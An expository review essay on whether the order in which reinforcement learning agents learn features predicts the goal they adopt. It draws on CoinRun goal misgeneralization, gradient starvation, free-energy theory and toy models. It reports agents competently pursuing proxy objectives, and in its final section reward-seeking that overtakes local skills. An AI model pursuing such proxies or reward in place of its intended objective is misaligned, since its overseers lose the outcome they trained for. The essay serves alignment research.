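# Testing whether the order in which an agent learns features predicts the goal it adopts

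## What the learning-order inference says

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward for some outcomes. A learning algorithm adjusts the agent's neural network so that behaviour that led to reward becomes more frequent. The result is a policy, a rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does next. Designers choose the reward to represent what they want the agent to pursue, called the intended objective. But other things often correlate with reward during training, and the agent can end up pursuing one of these proxy objectives instead. The learning-order inference is a proposal for predicting which one. Networks learn to detect some features of their environment, such as a wall or a coin, earlier than others, and the inference is that the first-learned feature that correlates with reward will become the agent's goal.

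### The CoinRun experiment

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) ran the experiment that raised the question, in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Later work usually cites the team's expanded 2022 version under Langosco's name. The experiment uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. A program generates the levels, so an agent cannot do well by memorising a few routes. The team trained an agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the far right.

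Then they moved the coin to a random, reachable spot, and the trained agent generally ignored it. The agent sometimes ran into the coin by accident, but it often went past it to the end of the level, handling the obstacles as competently as before. Reaching the right-hand end had coincided perfectly with reward in training, and the agent now pursued that objective.

To see how stable this result was, the team trained more agents with the coin in a random position in 2, 3, 6 or 11% of training levels. The more often the coin moved in training, the less often the agent skipped it in the test, and most of the improvement had already come at 2%. The share needed differs between environments. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, built three small maze games on the same pattern and varied the share of levels that separated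 the two objectives. In two of the games, agents pursued the proxy until the share reached about 10%, while in the third about 1% was enough. The coin also doesn't have to move far in training. In *CoinRun videos*, a set of recordings of trained agents, an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the right-hand fifth of the level went for the coin wherever it lay.

The agent's failure in CoinRun is a case of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent remains capable in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal. Koch and colleagues counted this separately from failures of capability, in which the agent died or got stuck before reaching either the coin or the end. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both failures in a single agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers flipped its view upside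 down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it skilfully followed the partner from one penalty to the next. The designers had not rewarded the wrong thing in either CoinRun or the sphere game.

"Goal" here describes an agent's behaviour. Koch and colleagues attribute an objective to an agent when doing so helps to predict what it will do, without assuming that the network explicitly represents that objective. An agent's adopted goal is the objective it competently pursues when the proxy and the intended objective conflict.

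Koch and colleagues name three conditions that such a failure plausibly requires. Training must be varied enough for the agent to acquire robust skills, some proxy must roughly track the reward during training, and that proxy must diverge from the reward afterwards. They add that these conditions are weak, since almost any realistic task meets the first two, and that meeting them does not determine whether the agent learns the proxy. That depends on the network's inductive biases, which are its built-in tendencies towards some solutions over others. The learning-order inference is an attempt to identify those tendencies from the course of training.

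### Why training reward cannot show which goal the agent learned

In the original CoinRun levels, an agent that seeks coins and an agent that runs to the right do the same things and earn the same reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended objective. They call a level distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short on the intended objective by more than a set amount. CoinRun is non-distinguishing when the coin is at the far right and usually distinguishing when the coin is elsewhere.

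When few training levels distinguish the proxy from the intended objective, the training reward barely penalizes a policy that pursues the proxy. If returns on every level lie between 0 and 1, and a share α of the training levels are distinguishing, a policy that perfectly pursues the proxy loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the rest, so its average shortfall is at most α. Real training stops short of the optimum. If it accepts any policy within ε of the optimum, and α is no larger than ε, it could accept the proxy-seeking policy. With 2% distinguishing levels, the penalty for ignoring the intended objective is at most 0.02 per level on average. With none, as in the original CoinRun, the penalty is zero, and training longer on the same levels would not change that.

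The argument establishes that goal misgeneralization is possible, but not which policy the learning algorithm will find, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that they do not model inductive bias. Shah and colleagues attribute the choice between policies that score equally well in training to inductive bias and chance, including the network's random starting weights. Anyone who wants to know the outcome has to test the agent in a distinguishing environment or find some other sign that predicts the test's result. Learning order is one candidate. CoinRun offers no evidence on whether it predicts the result, because Koch and colleagues examined agents after training and did not record which feature the network had learned first. They suggested that the agents learned to run right because it is a simple rule for choosing actions.

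### The three steps of the inference

To get from "the network learned this feature first" to "the agent will pursue it", three things have to be true:

1. **Predictable order.** Features become available to the network in an order that one can know in advance, or at least observe early in training.
2. **Takeover.** The first of these features that earns reward comes to steer the agent's behaviour as an objective.
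3. **Persistence.** It still does so when training ends.

Each can fail while the other two hold.

There is some support for a predictable order. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled examples, simpler features tend to be learned before complex ones, and that how common a feature is in the data also affects when the network learns it. For reinforcement learning, *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) derives a related prediction from a mathematical idealisation of the learning process: training should move from simple policies that perform poorly to complex ones that perform well.

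A general tendency may still be too coarse for a forecast about two particular features. Suppose that half of all training runs learn "right" first and the other half learn "coin" first, depending on the starting weights, and that whichever comes first always becomes the goal and stays the goal. Takeover and persistence would then hold in every run, but nobody could name the goal before training began. It is also unsafe to borrow a ranking of features from a similar task. Koch and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow gem in a maze, then offered it a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always chose the star, preferring colour to shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, also trained agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, but their agents tended to prefer shape. These findings concern what trained agents pursue,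 not when they learned each feature, but they are a reason not to assume that every network learns features in the same order.

Wall detection in CoinRun is an example of a failure of takeover. An agent has to jump over walls to get anywhere, so the ability to detect them probably develops early, and it helps the agent earn reward. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examined a network that had learned the game and found separate detectors for walls, the ends of platforms, buzzsaws and coins. The paper studied finished networks, so the early date for wall detection is a guess. The agent uses its wall detector to get past walls, and does not collect them or linger beside them.

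A feature can therefore strongly affect behaviour without being a goal. Hilton and colleagues showed this with buzzsaws, which kill the agent on contact. When they edited the network so that it could not detect buzzsaws, the share of levels the agent lost to them rose from 0.37% to 12.76%. Detecting buzzsaws clearly influenced what the agent did, even though it was not seeking them. So "the first feature that earns reward" is too broad. The inference has to be about features that could serve as objectives, meaning states the agent might try to bring about, and it requires a way to distinguish these from features that only help with navigation.

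The wall at the end of a CoinRun level is a harder case, because the network's two outputs point to different goals there. The learning algorithm that Koch and colleagues used trains an actor, which chooses the actions, and a critic, which helps train the actor by estimating how much reward is still to come. In the 2022 version of the paper, the team compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of a level. The estimates were much higher near the end of the level, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. If the actor had also learned to seek the wall, the agent would have stopped there or come back. But the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there, while the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. The critic had learned something like "be at the wall", while the actor had learned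 something like "move right".

The disagreement between the critic and the actor complicates any test of the inference. A researcher who looked only at the critic would conclude that the end wall had become the goal, but the agent's behaviour contradicts this. The adopted goal is a matter of what the agent does, so the actor determines which goal that is. But the critic and the actor may also have learned different features first, so a researcher making a claim about learning order has to specify which of the two it concerns.

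Persistence can fail too. Elliott and colleagues trained an agent to take the shortest path to a piece of cheese on a grid. In about a third of episodes the cheese lay in the top-left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. At first the agent moved up and left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. Later it headed for the top-left region and passed through the cheese if it could do so on the way. In the end it went directly to the cheese. Anyone forecasting the agent's goal from its behavior in the first phase would have wrongly predicted the corner.

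Shah and colleagues describe a similar reversal in a game where an agent earns reward by chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more are left standing. The agent learned continuously, without resets. At first it was so unskilled that chopping faster always increased its reward, and by its first peak of reward it was chopping trees indiscriminately. In most copies of the environment, it cut down all the trees. It then earned almost no reward for a long time before it learned to spare trees when few remained.

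In both cases the training reward worked against the early policy, because the cheese was often away from the corner and the bare forest yielded nothing. In the original CoinRun no training level penalises running right, so a change of goal there would need some other cause. The two examples show that an early policy does not last merely because it came first. They are much weaker evidence about whether it lasts when the reward gives the agent no reason to change, which is the inference's main concern. The alignment researcher Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, has suggested that it would last because a concept that already brings in reward deprives later concepts of the training signal they would need to replace it. When a commenter objected that it could easily turn out not to work like that, Turner agreed.

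### Correlation, prediction and cause

The claim that the first-learned feature becomes the goal can mean three things, which differ considerably in strength. The correlational claim is that, across training runs, the first-learned feature and the adopted goal coincide more often than expected by chance. The predictive claim is that learning order predicts the adopted goal better than salience does. Salience is how easily a given network extracts and uses a feature, apart from how well the feature predicts reward. The causal claim is that changing the learning order, while keeping everything else about the features the same, would change the adopted goal.

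The correlational claim could easily be true while the other two are false. Koch and colleagues say an agent is more likely to learn a proxy when the proxy is simpler than the true reward, gives more frequent feedback, or is easier to predict. They don't list learning order, though they don't present the list as complete. But each of these circumstances would plausibly also make a network learn the proxy sooner. An agent might both learn a feature first and adopt it as its goal because the feature is easy, even if the order has no effect.

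Suppose an agent is trained a hundred times in an environment where "right" is more salient than "coin". In ninety runs the network learns "right" first, and the agent ends up running right. The other ten runs, in which the network learns "coin" first, test whether order predicts the goal better than salience does. If those ten agents also run right, salience predicts all hundred results and order gets ten wrong. If they go for the coin, order predicts all hundred and salience gets ten wrong. Even then, the order may not have caused the goal, because the starting weights in those ten networks may have favoured the coin and so produced both the early learning and the final goal. To rule this out, an experimenter has to change the order deliberately.

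A reliable correlation between learning order and the adopted goal is enough for an early warning partway through training, though it is of little use if measuring salience before training would have given the same answer. Someone who hopes to give an agent the right goal by teaching it the right feature first needs the causal claim that learning order affects which goal the agent adopts.

Some experiments do change the order of learning. Brown and Young trained agents in two stages, rewarding a different object in each, and then let them choose between pairs of objects. Values from the first stage persisted through the second, and when the two objects shared a feature, swapping the stages could significantly change the agent's final preference. This is evidence that order can have an effect, but Brown and Young changed which object earned reward between stages, whereas the learning-order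 inference concerns two features that both accompany reward throughout a single run.

Lampinen and colleagues describe a small network that learned to classify inputs correctly by both an easy feature and a hard one. The easy feature accounted for over half of the variation in the network's last internal layer, and the hard one for about 5%. When the network learned the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but did not close, so both the learning order and the nature of the features affected it. This does not directly test whether order predicts goals, because the experiment measured how strongly the network represented each feature, and a classifier has no goal to adopt.

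## Why the first-learned feature may become the goal

The case for the learning-order inference combines two ideas, both of which have a mathematical basis in simple networks. The first is that gradient training, which adjusts a network's weights in small steps to reduce its error or raise its reward, tends to learn strong features before weak ones. The second is that once one feature earns nearly all the reward, little signal remains for learning another that would earn the same reward. If both hold, the proxy learned first could persist for the reason Turner suggested.

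### Why some features come first

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the learning process for a network with two layers of weights and no nonlinear steps. A feature passes through one weight on its way into the middle of the network and another on its way out, so its contribution to the output, u, is the product of the two. The feature's strength, s, is how strongly it correlates with the correct output in the training data. During training, u changes according to

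τ du/dt = 2u(s − u),

where τ is a time constant that is larger when the learning rate is smaller. Growth is slow at first, because each weight's update is proportional to the other weight and both start small. It then speeds up and levels off as u approaches s. The time u takes to get from a starting value u₀ to a level u₁ is

t = (τ/2s) ln[u₁(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u₁))].

Suppose two features start at a level of 0.001, one with strength 3 and the other with strength 1. The stronger feature reaches 0.5 after 1.07τ and the weaker after 3.45τ, so the network learns the stronger one about three times as fast. When the stronger feature is halfway to its final level, the weaker is at about 1% of its own. Learning time depends only logarithmically on the starting level, so the weaker feature would have to start about a hundred times higher to reach 0.5 at the same time as the stronger one. Small differences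 in the starting weights would therefore rarely change the order.

The formula assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated and that the two weights start small and equal. Saxe and colleagues found that it was also approximately right for simulated linear networks with small random starting weights and for a nonlinear network on the same task, though they warn that the nonlinear result probably depends on the task.

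The solved case supports a predictable order, but it gives no reason to expect takeover. Each feature there accounts for a different part of the correct output, so the weaker one eventually reaches its full level regardless of the stronger one. In the original CoinRun levels, by contrast, the coin and the right-hand end account for the same reward. They also predict it equally well, so s, which measures predictivity, is the same for both, and any difference in learning speed would have to come from salience.

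Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) offer a way to treat salience mathematically in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*. They split a network's output into components, each with a number λ that sets how fast the network learns it. The remaining error in a component shrinks in proportion to e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate and t is time. In linear networks, a misleading "shortcut" feature that most training examples share has a large λ, so the network learns it sooner. The feature also has more influence on the output once training has converged. The team found the same pattern in experiments with nonlinear networks, including the image classifier ResNet-18.

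Lim and colleagues derived the shortcut's lasting influence from the best-fitting solution, which is the same whatever path training takes to reach it. The result looks like takeover and persistence together, but the shortcut is learned early and stays influential because it is common in the data, so the correlational claim is true here and the causal claim is not.

### Gradient starvation

The order itself can matter only if learning one feature interferes with learning another. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Combes et al., 2018) describes such an effect in classifiers and names it gradient starvation. Frequent features use up the training signal that rarer ones need, so the network learns the rarer ones more slowly.

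*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) analyses the effect for cross-entropy, the usual measure of error in training classifiers. Under cross-entropy, each example pushes on the network in proportion to the probability that the network still gives to wrong answers. The push is 0.4 when the network gives the right answer a probability of 0.6, and 0.01 when it gives it 0.99. Once a fast feature lets the network classify most examples confidently, those examples contribute almost nothing to learning the other features they contain.

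The team showed this with two classes of points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. The team then shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could barely separate the classes, and the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard methods for preventing overfitting did not change this, because the error was already close to zero and the network had almost nothing left to learn from.

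An experiment with coloured handwritten digits shows how badly such a network can fail. The network had to tell low digits from high ones. Colour matched the label 80 to 90% of the time in the training data, but only 10% of the time in the test. Accuracy fell from 91.1% in training to 23.7% in the test, well below the 50% expected from guessing. A network that saw only grey digits reached 73.0%, so the shapes were learnable. Pezeshki and colleagues then added a penalty on large outputs, which stops the network from becoming so confident that the training signal disappears, and test accuracy rose to 68.4%. The improvement supports their explanation, although they used the test environment to tune the penalty.

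However, colour also predicted the labels better than shape did in this experiment. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so shape could predict at most 75% of them. The network may have relied on colour rather than shape partly for this reason, whereas the inference from learning order concerns features that predict reward about equally well.

The theorem in the paper also concerns strength more than order. It shows that, for two coupled features in a simplified network, the network's final response to the weaker feature shrinks as the stronger feature gets stronger. The analysis includes a penalty on large weights, which leaves the simplified network with a single best solution. Training that ran to completion would reach this solution even if the weaker feature had a head start. Order can have a lasting effect only if training stops before reaching such a solution, or if several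 solutions are equally good and the path of training determines which one the network reaches.

### The fading signal in reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learner is trained on rewards rather than labels. Policy-gradient algorithms, a common way of training agents, compare the rewards of different attempts and make the actions that led to higher rewards more likely. When nearly every attempt earns full reward, the rewards barely differ, so these algorithms have little basis for changing the agent's behavior.

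*Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) derives this for a simple choice task with a reward of 1 for the right action and 0 otherwise. If J is the agent's probability of choosing correctly, the policy gradient is proportional to J(1 − J). The corresponding factor in supervised learning is 1 − J. The extra J arises because an agent can only reinforce successes it happens to produce. J(1 − J) is 0.25 when J is 0.5, about 0.02 when J is 0.98, and about 0.001 when J is 0.999.

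Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved a more general limit in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*. For any single input, the size of the average policy gradient is at most the standard deviation of the reward, raised to the power 2/3, times a factor that depends on the network and its output length. A similar limit applies to PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm. The researchers focused mainly on inputs on which a language model keeps failing, but the limit also applies to those on which it keeps succeeding.

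Suppose running right already earns the reward on almost every CoinRun level. Heading for the coin as well then earns nothing extra on those levels, so training has almost no basis for favouring it. The optimiser may recover some of the signal. Razin and colleagues used Adam, which rescales the gradient for a whole batch of inputs. Inputs with little variation in reward still contributed little, because the other inputs outweighed them. But if the agent earned nearly full reward on every level, no inputs would dominate in this way, and rescaling might make the small remaining differences in reward matter more.

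Starvation can also be temporary. When Schaul and colleagues trained one network on two tasks with shared weights, progress on one could stall or reverse progress on the other until the network had mastered the first. The slower task had its own reward, so the network eventually learned it. In the original CoinRun levels, seeking the coin earns no reward beyond what running right already earns, so an agent trained on them might never learn to seek it.

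### A worked example with two cues

A small calculation shows how speed and a fading signal could together determine a goal. Suppose an agent can use two cues, a proxy and an intended one, which always favour the same action in training. Each cue contributes an amount c to the agent's preference for that action, and c grows at the rate

dc/dt = a · c · g.

Here a is the cue's salience and g is the learning signal, which falls to zero as reward saturates. As in the equation Saxe and colleagues solved, a cue's contribution grows in proportion to its current size and to how much remains to be learned. Unlike in that equation, the cues share a single learning signal because they predict the same reward.

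Suppose a is 2 for the proxy and 1 for the intended cue, and both contributions start at 0.01. Because the two share a signal, the intended cue's growth factor is the square root of the proxy's, whatever the exact form of g. When the proxy's contribution has grown 400-fold, to 4, the intended cue's has grown 20-fold, to 0.2. An agent that chooses by a logistic rule then takes the rewarded action about 98.5% of the time, and learning has almost stopped.

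In a distinguishing environment, where the cues favour different actions, the agent would follow the proxy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(4 − 0.2))), or about 98%. The proxy's contribution is 20 times as large as the intended cue's, although the proxy was only twice as salient. More training would widen the gap, since the intended cue would reach only 0.28 by the time the proxy reached 8.

Next, we train the intended cue alone until it reaches 4, and only then introduce the proxy at 0.01. The agent already earns nearly full reward, so g is close to zero and the proxy barely grows. When the two cues conflict, the agent follows the intended one about 98% of the time. The preference has reversed, although the proxy is still twice as salient. If real agents learned this way, the causal claim would be true.

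A smaller head start can also be enough, but only if it is large relative to the difference in salience. The table below shows the effect of varying the intended cue's starting value, assuming learning effectively stops when the two contributions add up to 4.2.

| Intended cue at the start (proxy at 0.01) | Proxy at the end | Intended cue at the end | Choice when the cues conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
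| 0.01 | 4.0 | 0.2 | proxy, 98% |
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 1.6 | proxy, 73% |
| 0.145 | 2.1 | 2.1 | even |
| 4 | 0.01 | 4.2 | intended cue, 98% |

In the run that starts the intended cue at 0.1, that cue stays ahead until both contributions reach 1, so the agent learned it first under any onset threshold between 0.1 and 1. The proxy still overtakes it and prevails in most conflicts. Even in a model built to favour the inference from learning order to goal, a first-learned cue prevails over a more salient one only if its lead is large enough to last until the signal fades.

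### Rich-get-richer dynamics

An early lead can also come from what the agent happens to do at the start of training. Geodesic, a research group that studies how to prepare language models for reinforcement learning, published toy models of this in 2026. In the simplest, the agent has three actions. Two earn the same high reward and the third earns less. At each step, the score behind an action changes in proportion to the action's probability times the difference between its reward and the current average reward. Since the two best actions earn the same reward, the one that starts out more probable gets the larger boost, which makes it more probable still. Geodesic calls this a rich-get-richer effect.

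Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, proved the underlying result for a mixture of fixed policies. Policies that earn less than the maximum reward die out, and when two policies both earn the maximum, the ratio of the more probable to the less probable keeps rising. The saturation that protects the more probable policy's lead also slows the growth of that lead, because the ratio rises more slowly as the average reward approaches the maximum.

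The theorem describes exact gradients, but real training estimates them from a limited number of attempts. Geodesic simulated this with the two best actions equally likely at the start. With small batches and large steps, runs ended with very different preferences, depending on which action came up in the first few samples. In such training, nobody could predict from salience alone which action the agent would come to prefer, but it might still be possible to predict this from a measurement taken shortly after the start.

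In another of the group's models, which resembles CoinRun more closely, an agent mixes three internal patterns that Geodesic labels ineffective, aligned and misaligned. The aligned and misaligned patterns produce identical behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. Three simulated runs began with different shares of these two patterns and improved identically during training, but only the run that began with more of the aligned pattern behaved well in the new situation.

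*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about GRPO, an algorithm that trains language models by comparing groups of answers to the same prompt. In their mathematical model, if the grader is better than chance, whichever correct type of solution starts with the highest probability eventually displaces all the others. A type of solution that starts with zero probability never appears, because the algorithm only strengthens what the model already produces. Their experiments on programming tasks tested a different prediction, about how unreliable a grader can be before training fails.

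Barzdukas and colleagues trained a small language model from Google's Gemma family. They first taught it to answer as one of two characters. "Alice" answered questions with label A correctly and refused those with label B, and "Bob" did the opposite. Reinforcement learning on A questions alone then made the model answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions, although the two sets differed only in their labels. The experiment shows that training can select a whole pattern of behaviour, including parts that it never rewarded. But answering as Alice earned more reward than answering as Bob on the training questions, so the experiment does not test whether one policy's lead over another grows when both are equally rewarded.

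The argument depends on equal reward. When Geodesic gave honest work a reward of 0.8 and cheating a reward of 1, a strong start for honest work only delayed the switch to cheating. The group also says that its toy models do not prove that language models behave this way.

### What the argument assumes

The argument applies most strongly when the proxy and the intended objective are almost perfectly correlated in training. On levels where they conflict, an agent that follows the proxy loses reward. If some of its attempts still reach the intended objective, those attempts earn more, and training makes the agent rely more on the intended cue and less on the proxy. But this signal also fades if the agent follows the proxy so reliably that it almost never succeeds on these levels. In CoinRun, a small share of conflicting levels produced most of the improvement.

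Small starting weights also matter because they let a modest difference in learning speed compound into a large difference in contribution. If both cues in the worked example start at 1 instead of 0.01, the proxy ends at 2.6 and the intended cue at 1.6, and the agent follows the proxy in 73% of conflicts instead of 98%.

*The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) reports a related effect in networks that had to connect several kinds of input to several kinds of output. The networks were trained on only some of the combinations, and could fit these perfectly either by learning each one separately or by sending them all through a shared pathway. The shared pathway learned faster because more of the training passed through it, and it came to dominate. As a result, networks trained on about 40% of the combinations could also handle the rest. This happened only with small starting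 weights. With large ones, the networks fitted the training data equally well but failed on the other combinations.

This is some of the best evidence for takeover, because the solutions had the same training error. Learning speed determined which one the network adopted, and therefore how it generalised. However, the evidence comes from supervised learning. It also may not apply to networks that were trained extensively before reinforcement learning, because they do not start from small random weights.

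The hardest assumption to check is that a goal behaves like the weight on a feature. In the worked example, the cue with the larger number wins. A CoinRun agent needs little more than a fixed preference for one direction to run right, but to seek the coin it must connect the coin's position to different movements in different places. These two behaviors may not compete the way two numbers do. The CoinRun network that Hilton and colleagues examined did have a coin detector, so any starvation that occurred did not stop it from representing the coin.

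Exact theory has not yet settled whether the assumption holds for reinforcement learning. In *RL Perceptron*, Patel, Lee and colleagues (2025) solved a model in which a single-layer network makes a series of two-way decisions and receives a reward only if they meet a set standard, such as all being correct. Their equations closely match simulated training. But the network's actions do not affect what it observes next, and it has only one correct rule to learn, so no proxy competes with the intended objective.

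## Why the first-learned feature may not become the goal

The case for the learning-order inference assumes that later learning cannot undo an early lead. One objection is that a simple early policy may last only until the agent has enough experience to support a more complex policy that earns more reward. Another is that the first-learned feature often becomes the goal, but not because it was learned first. A feature's salience may make the network learn it early and also make the agent keep it, in which case the order itself has no effect on the goal.

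### How a better policy replaces a simple one

Elliott and colleagues derive replacement from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models such as neural networks, in which many settings of the weights can produce the same behaviour. The theory describes an idealised learner that spreads probability over all settings of the weights and shifts it as trajectories come in, each trajectory being one complete attempt at a level. The probability shifts towards settings with low regret, which is the gap between the average reward a policy earns and the most any available policy could earn.

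Low regret is not the only thing that attracts probability. Some policies survive many small changes to the weights, so they take up a lot of room among the possible settings. Others need the weights to be just so. The local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, captures this difference: the more room a policy has, the lower its λ, and the simpler it is in the theory's sense. The two influences combine in a quantity called the free energy,

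F = nG + λ log n,

where n is the number of trajectories, G is the policy's regret and the logarithm is natural. The formula leaves out smaller terms. The probability that the learner gives to a policy and its close neighbours is proportional to e^(−F), so it favours the policy with the lowest F.

Take a simple policy and a complex one that earns more. Let δG be the extra regret of the simple policy and δλ the extra complexity of the complex one. Subtracting the complex policy's free energy from the simple policy's gives

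nδG − δλ log n.

While this is negative, the learner prefers the simple policy. But n grows faster than log n, so the first term eventually wins. The preference switches at the number of trajectories n* that satisfies

n*/log n* = δλ/δG.

Suppose δλ is 100 and δG is 0.05. The right-hand side is then 2,000, and n* is about 19,800. After 10,000 trajectories, the simple policy's free energy is lower by about 421, so the odds in its favour are about e^421 to 1. After 40,000, the complex policy's free energy is lower by about 940. The change is sudden, with odds of about 90 to 1 in favour of the simple policy a hundred trajectories before the crossover and about 90 to 1 in favour of the complex policy a hundred trajectories after it.

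A complexity gap of 100 is realistic for at least one small task. In the cheese gridworld, Elliott and colleagues estimated an average λ of 28 for the first phase of behaviour, 126 for the second and 329 for the third, which gives gaps of about 98 and 203.

The crossover comes later as the simple policy's disadvantage shrinks. With δλ fixed at 100:

| Extra regret of the simple policy (δG) | Trajectories before the switch (n*) |
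|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19,800 |
| 0.02 | 54,500 |
| 0.01 | 117,000 |
| 0.001 | 1.4 million |
| 0 | no switch |

The 0.02 row corresponds to the most that a perfect proxy-seeker can lose when 2% of training levels distinguish the two objectives. The last row corresponds to the original CoinRun levels. There the difference in free energy is −δλ log n, which is always negative and grows in magnitude with n, so more training strengthens the preference for the simpler policy. If the proxy is simpler than the intended objective and the two are perfectly correlated, both this theory and the gradient starvation argument predict that the agent will keep the proxy. Agents that had only found the cheese in the corner during training did keep going to the corner.

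The two accounts make different predictions if the agent learns the complex feature first. Under gradient starvation, the complex feature would use up the learning signal and continue to determine the agent's behaviour. The free-energy formula does not depend on which policies the learner favoured earlier, so the agent would still end up with the simple policy. An experiment in which the agent learns the simple proxy first and keeps it supports both accounts equally.

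### Whether real training follows the formula

The crossover at 19,800 trajectories is not a forecast for an actual training run, partly because it depends on the units of reward. If a game gave ten points for a success instead of one, δG would rise from 0.05 to 0.5 and the crossover would fall to about 1,460 trajectories, though the task would be no easier. A forecast would also require λ for a policy the agent has not yet learned.

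The mathematics gives weaker support for predicting a crossover than for predicting none. Elliott and colleagues prove the formula for optimal policies by assuming that no trajectory can earn more than the best expected return from its starting point. Deterministic environments meet this assumption if the network can represent an optimal policy. Simple early policies are best only among their neighbours, and for such policies the formula needs a further condition that a researcher would have to check case by case. The omitted terms also matter, because the learner's initial probabilities can delay or prevent a switch.

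The largest gap is between the idealised learner and gradient training. Elliott and colleagues say that nobody has yet worked out the exact relationship between the two, and they treat the theory as a source of predictions to test. The idealised learner can shift its probability to a distant policy as soon as the balance favours it, but a network must reach that policy through a series of small changes. A reinforcement learner can also only strengthen behaviour that it sometimes produces.

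*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) found that reinforcement learning sometimes replaced a pretrained model's habit and sometimes failed to. In one of its games, the familiar action of using a key usually worked, but switching to a hammer was sometimes better. In all six training set-ups, decisions in which habit and evidence conflicted moved towards the better choice, even though the agent had used the key in most of the rewarded games, which might have been expected to entrench the habit. On new problems, training closed between 74 and 95% of the gap in reward between the original model and the best possible policy.

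The result reversed when the model hardly ever tried the hammer. Training kept rewarding the key and reduced the hammer's already small probability by between a quarter and a half. So an early policy can outlast a better one, even when δG is well above zero, if the agent rarely tries the better one. A forecast therefore needs to consider how often the agent behaves in the better way by chance, as well as regret and complexity.

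### The same trade-off in supervised learning

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, reach a similar conclusion from the theory of data compression. They treat a network as if it were looking for the shortest description of its training labels. The description has two parts: the bits needed to state a rule, and the bits needed to record the labels given that rule. A poor rule is short to state, but makes the labels expensive to record. Leaving out a cost that is the same for every rule, the expected total is

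L + N·D,

where L is the length of the rule, N is the number of training examples and D is the average number of extra bits per example that the rule's inaccuracy costs.

With few examples, L dominates and the simple rule is preferred. The complex rule is preferred once the total bits it saves exceed its extra length. If it takes 1,000 more bits to state and saves 0.1 bits per example, the switch happens at 10,000 examples. If the two rules are equally accurate, the complex rule saves nothing, so the simple rule is always preferred. This is also true in the free-energy formula, but there the simple rule's advantage increases with log n, whereas here it stays constant as the data grow.

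To test the theory, the team trained networks to tell low handwritten digits from high ones, as in the gradient starvation experiment, but with three clues in each image. The digit's shape determined the label, apart from added noise. Its colour was a simple shortcut, correlated with the label to a degree that varied between groups of images. The last column of pixels held a watermark, one of a set of random patterns specific to the group. A network could use the watermarks only by memorising them, so the researchers could make this clue more complex by enlarging the set. They could also adjust the reliability of each clue separately.

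They then estimated the description length of the competing rules and compared the clues the theory predicted at each N with those that trained networks used. The networks moved through the same sequence of rules as the ideal compressor. When colour and shape are the competing clues, the theory predicts that the network will rely on colour when data are scarce and on shape when there are enough examples to justify the more complex rule.

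When images have watermarks, more data can do harm. A rule that identifies an image's group and adjusts its answer to match is more accurate in training than shape alone, but it can fail on a new group. Shape is the simpler feature here, and a network with enough data will probably abandon it for the more accurate rule. Replacing early features therefore doesn't guarantee a better goal. An agent could first learn the intended objective and later drop it for a complicated proxy that earns slightly more reward.

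The experiment varies the number of examples, not the training time. A network trained on 50,000 images is not a later checkpoint of one trained on 1,000, so the sequence of rules across values of N is not a learning order in the sense used here. The networks also learned from labels and had no goals. For an agent that meets new levels as it trains, data and training time increase together, so a parallel is plausible, but Marty and colleagues did not test for one.

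### Strategies that work in many environments

In both theories, a complex policy replaces a simple one because it does better on the training data. A strategy may also overtake an earlier one because it is useful in more situations, even if both can eventually earn the same reward. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes the general idea as a behavioural selection model. The model uses two factors to predict which patterns of reasoning an AI will end up with: how much each pattern leads to behaviour that causes the pattern to be reinforced, and how likely the pattern was to begin with.

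*Physics of RL*, an essay that builds a mathematical toy model on this idea, applies it to reward-seeking, which means habitually reasoning about how to obtain reward and then acting on that reasoning. The alternative is a set of local skills, habits that earn reward in one environment without any thought of reward. In each environment the expected reward is

pR + (1 − p)L,

where p is the probability that the agent reasons about reward on a given attempt, R is the average reward when it does and L is the average reward when it does not. The agent gets better at each approach with practice, and gets more practice at whichever it uses more. Either approach can eventually reach full reward.

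In a single environment, reward-seeking can prevail over a local skill if it earns more at first and the skill doesn't catch up too quickly, or if the two start out equal and reward-seeking improves much faster. Adding environments favors reward-seeking if progress in it carries over from one environment to another and progress in local skills mostly does not, because each new environment then speeds up reward-seeking in all of them.

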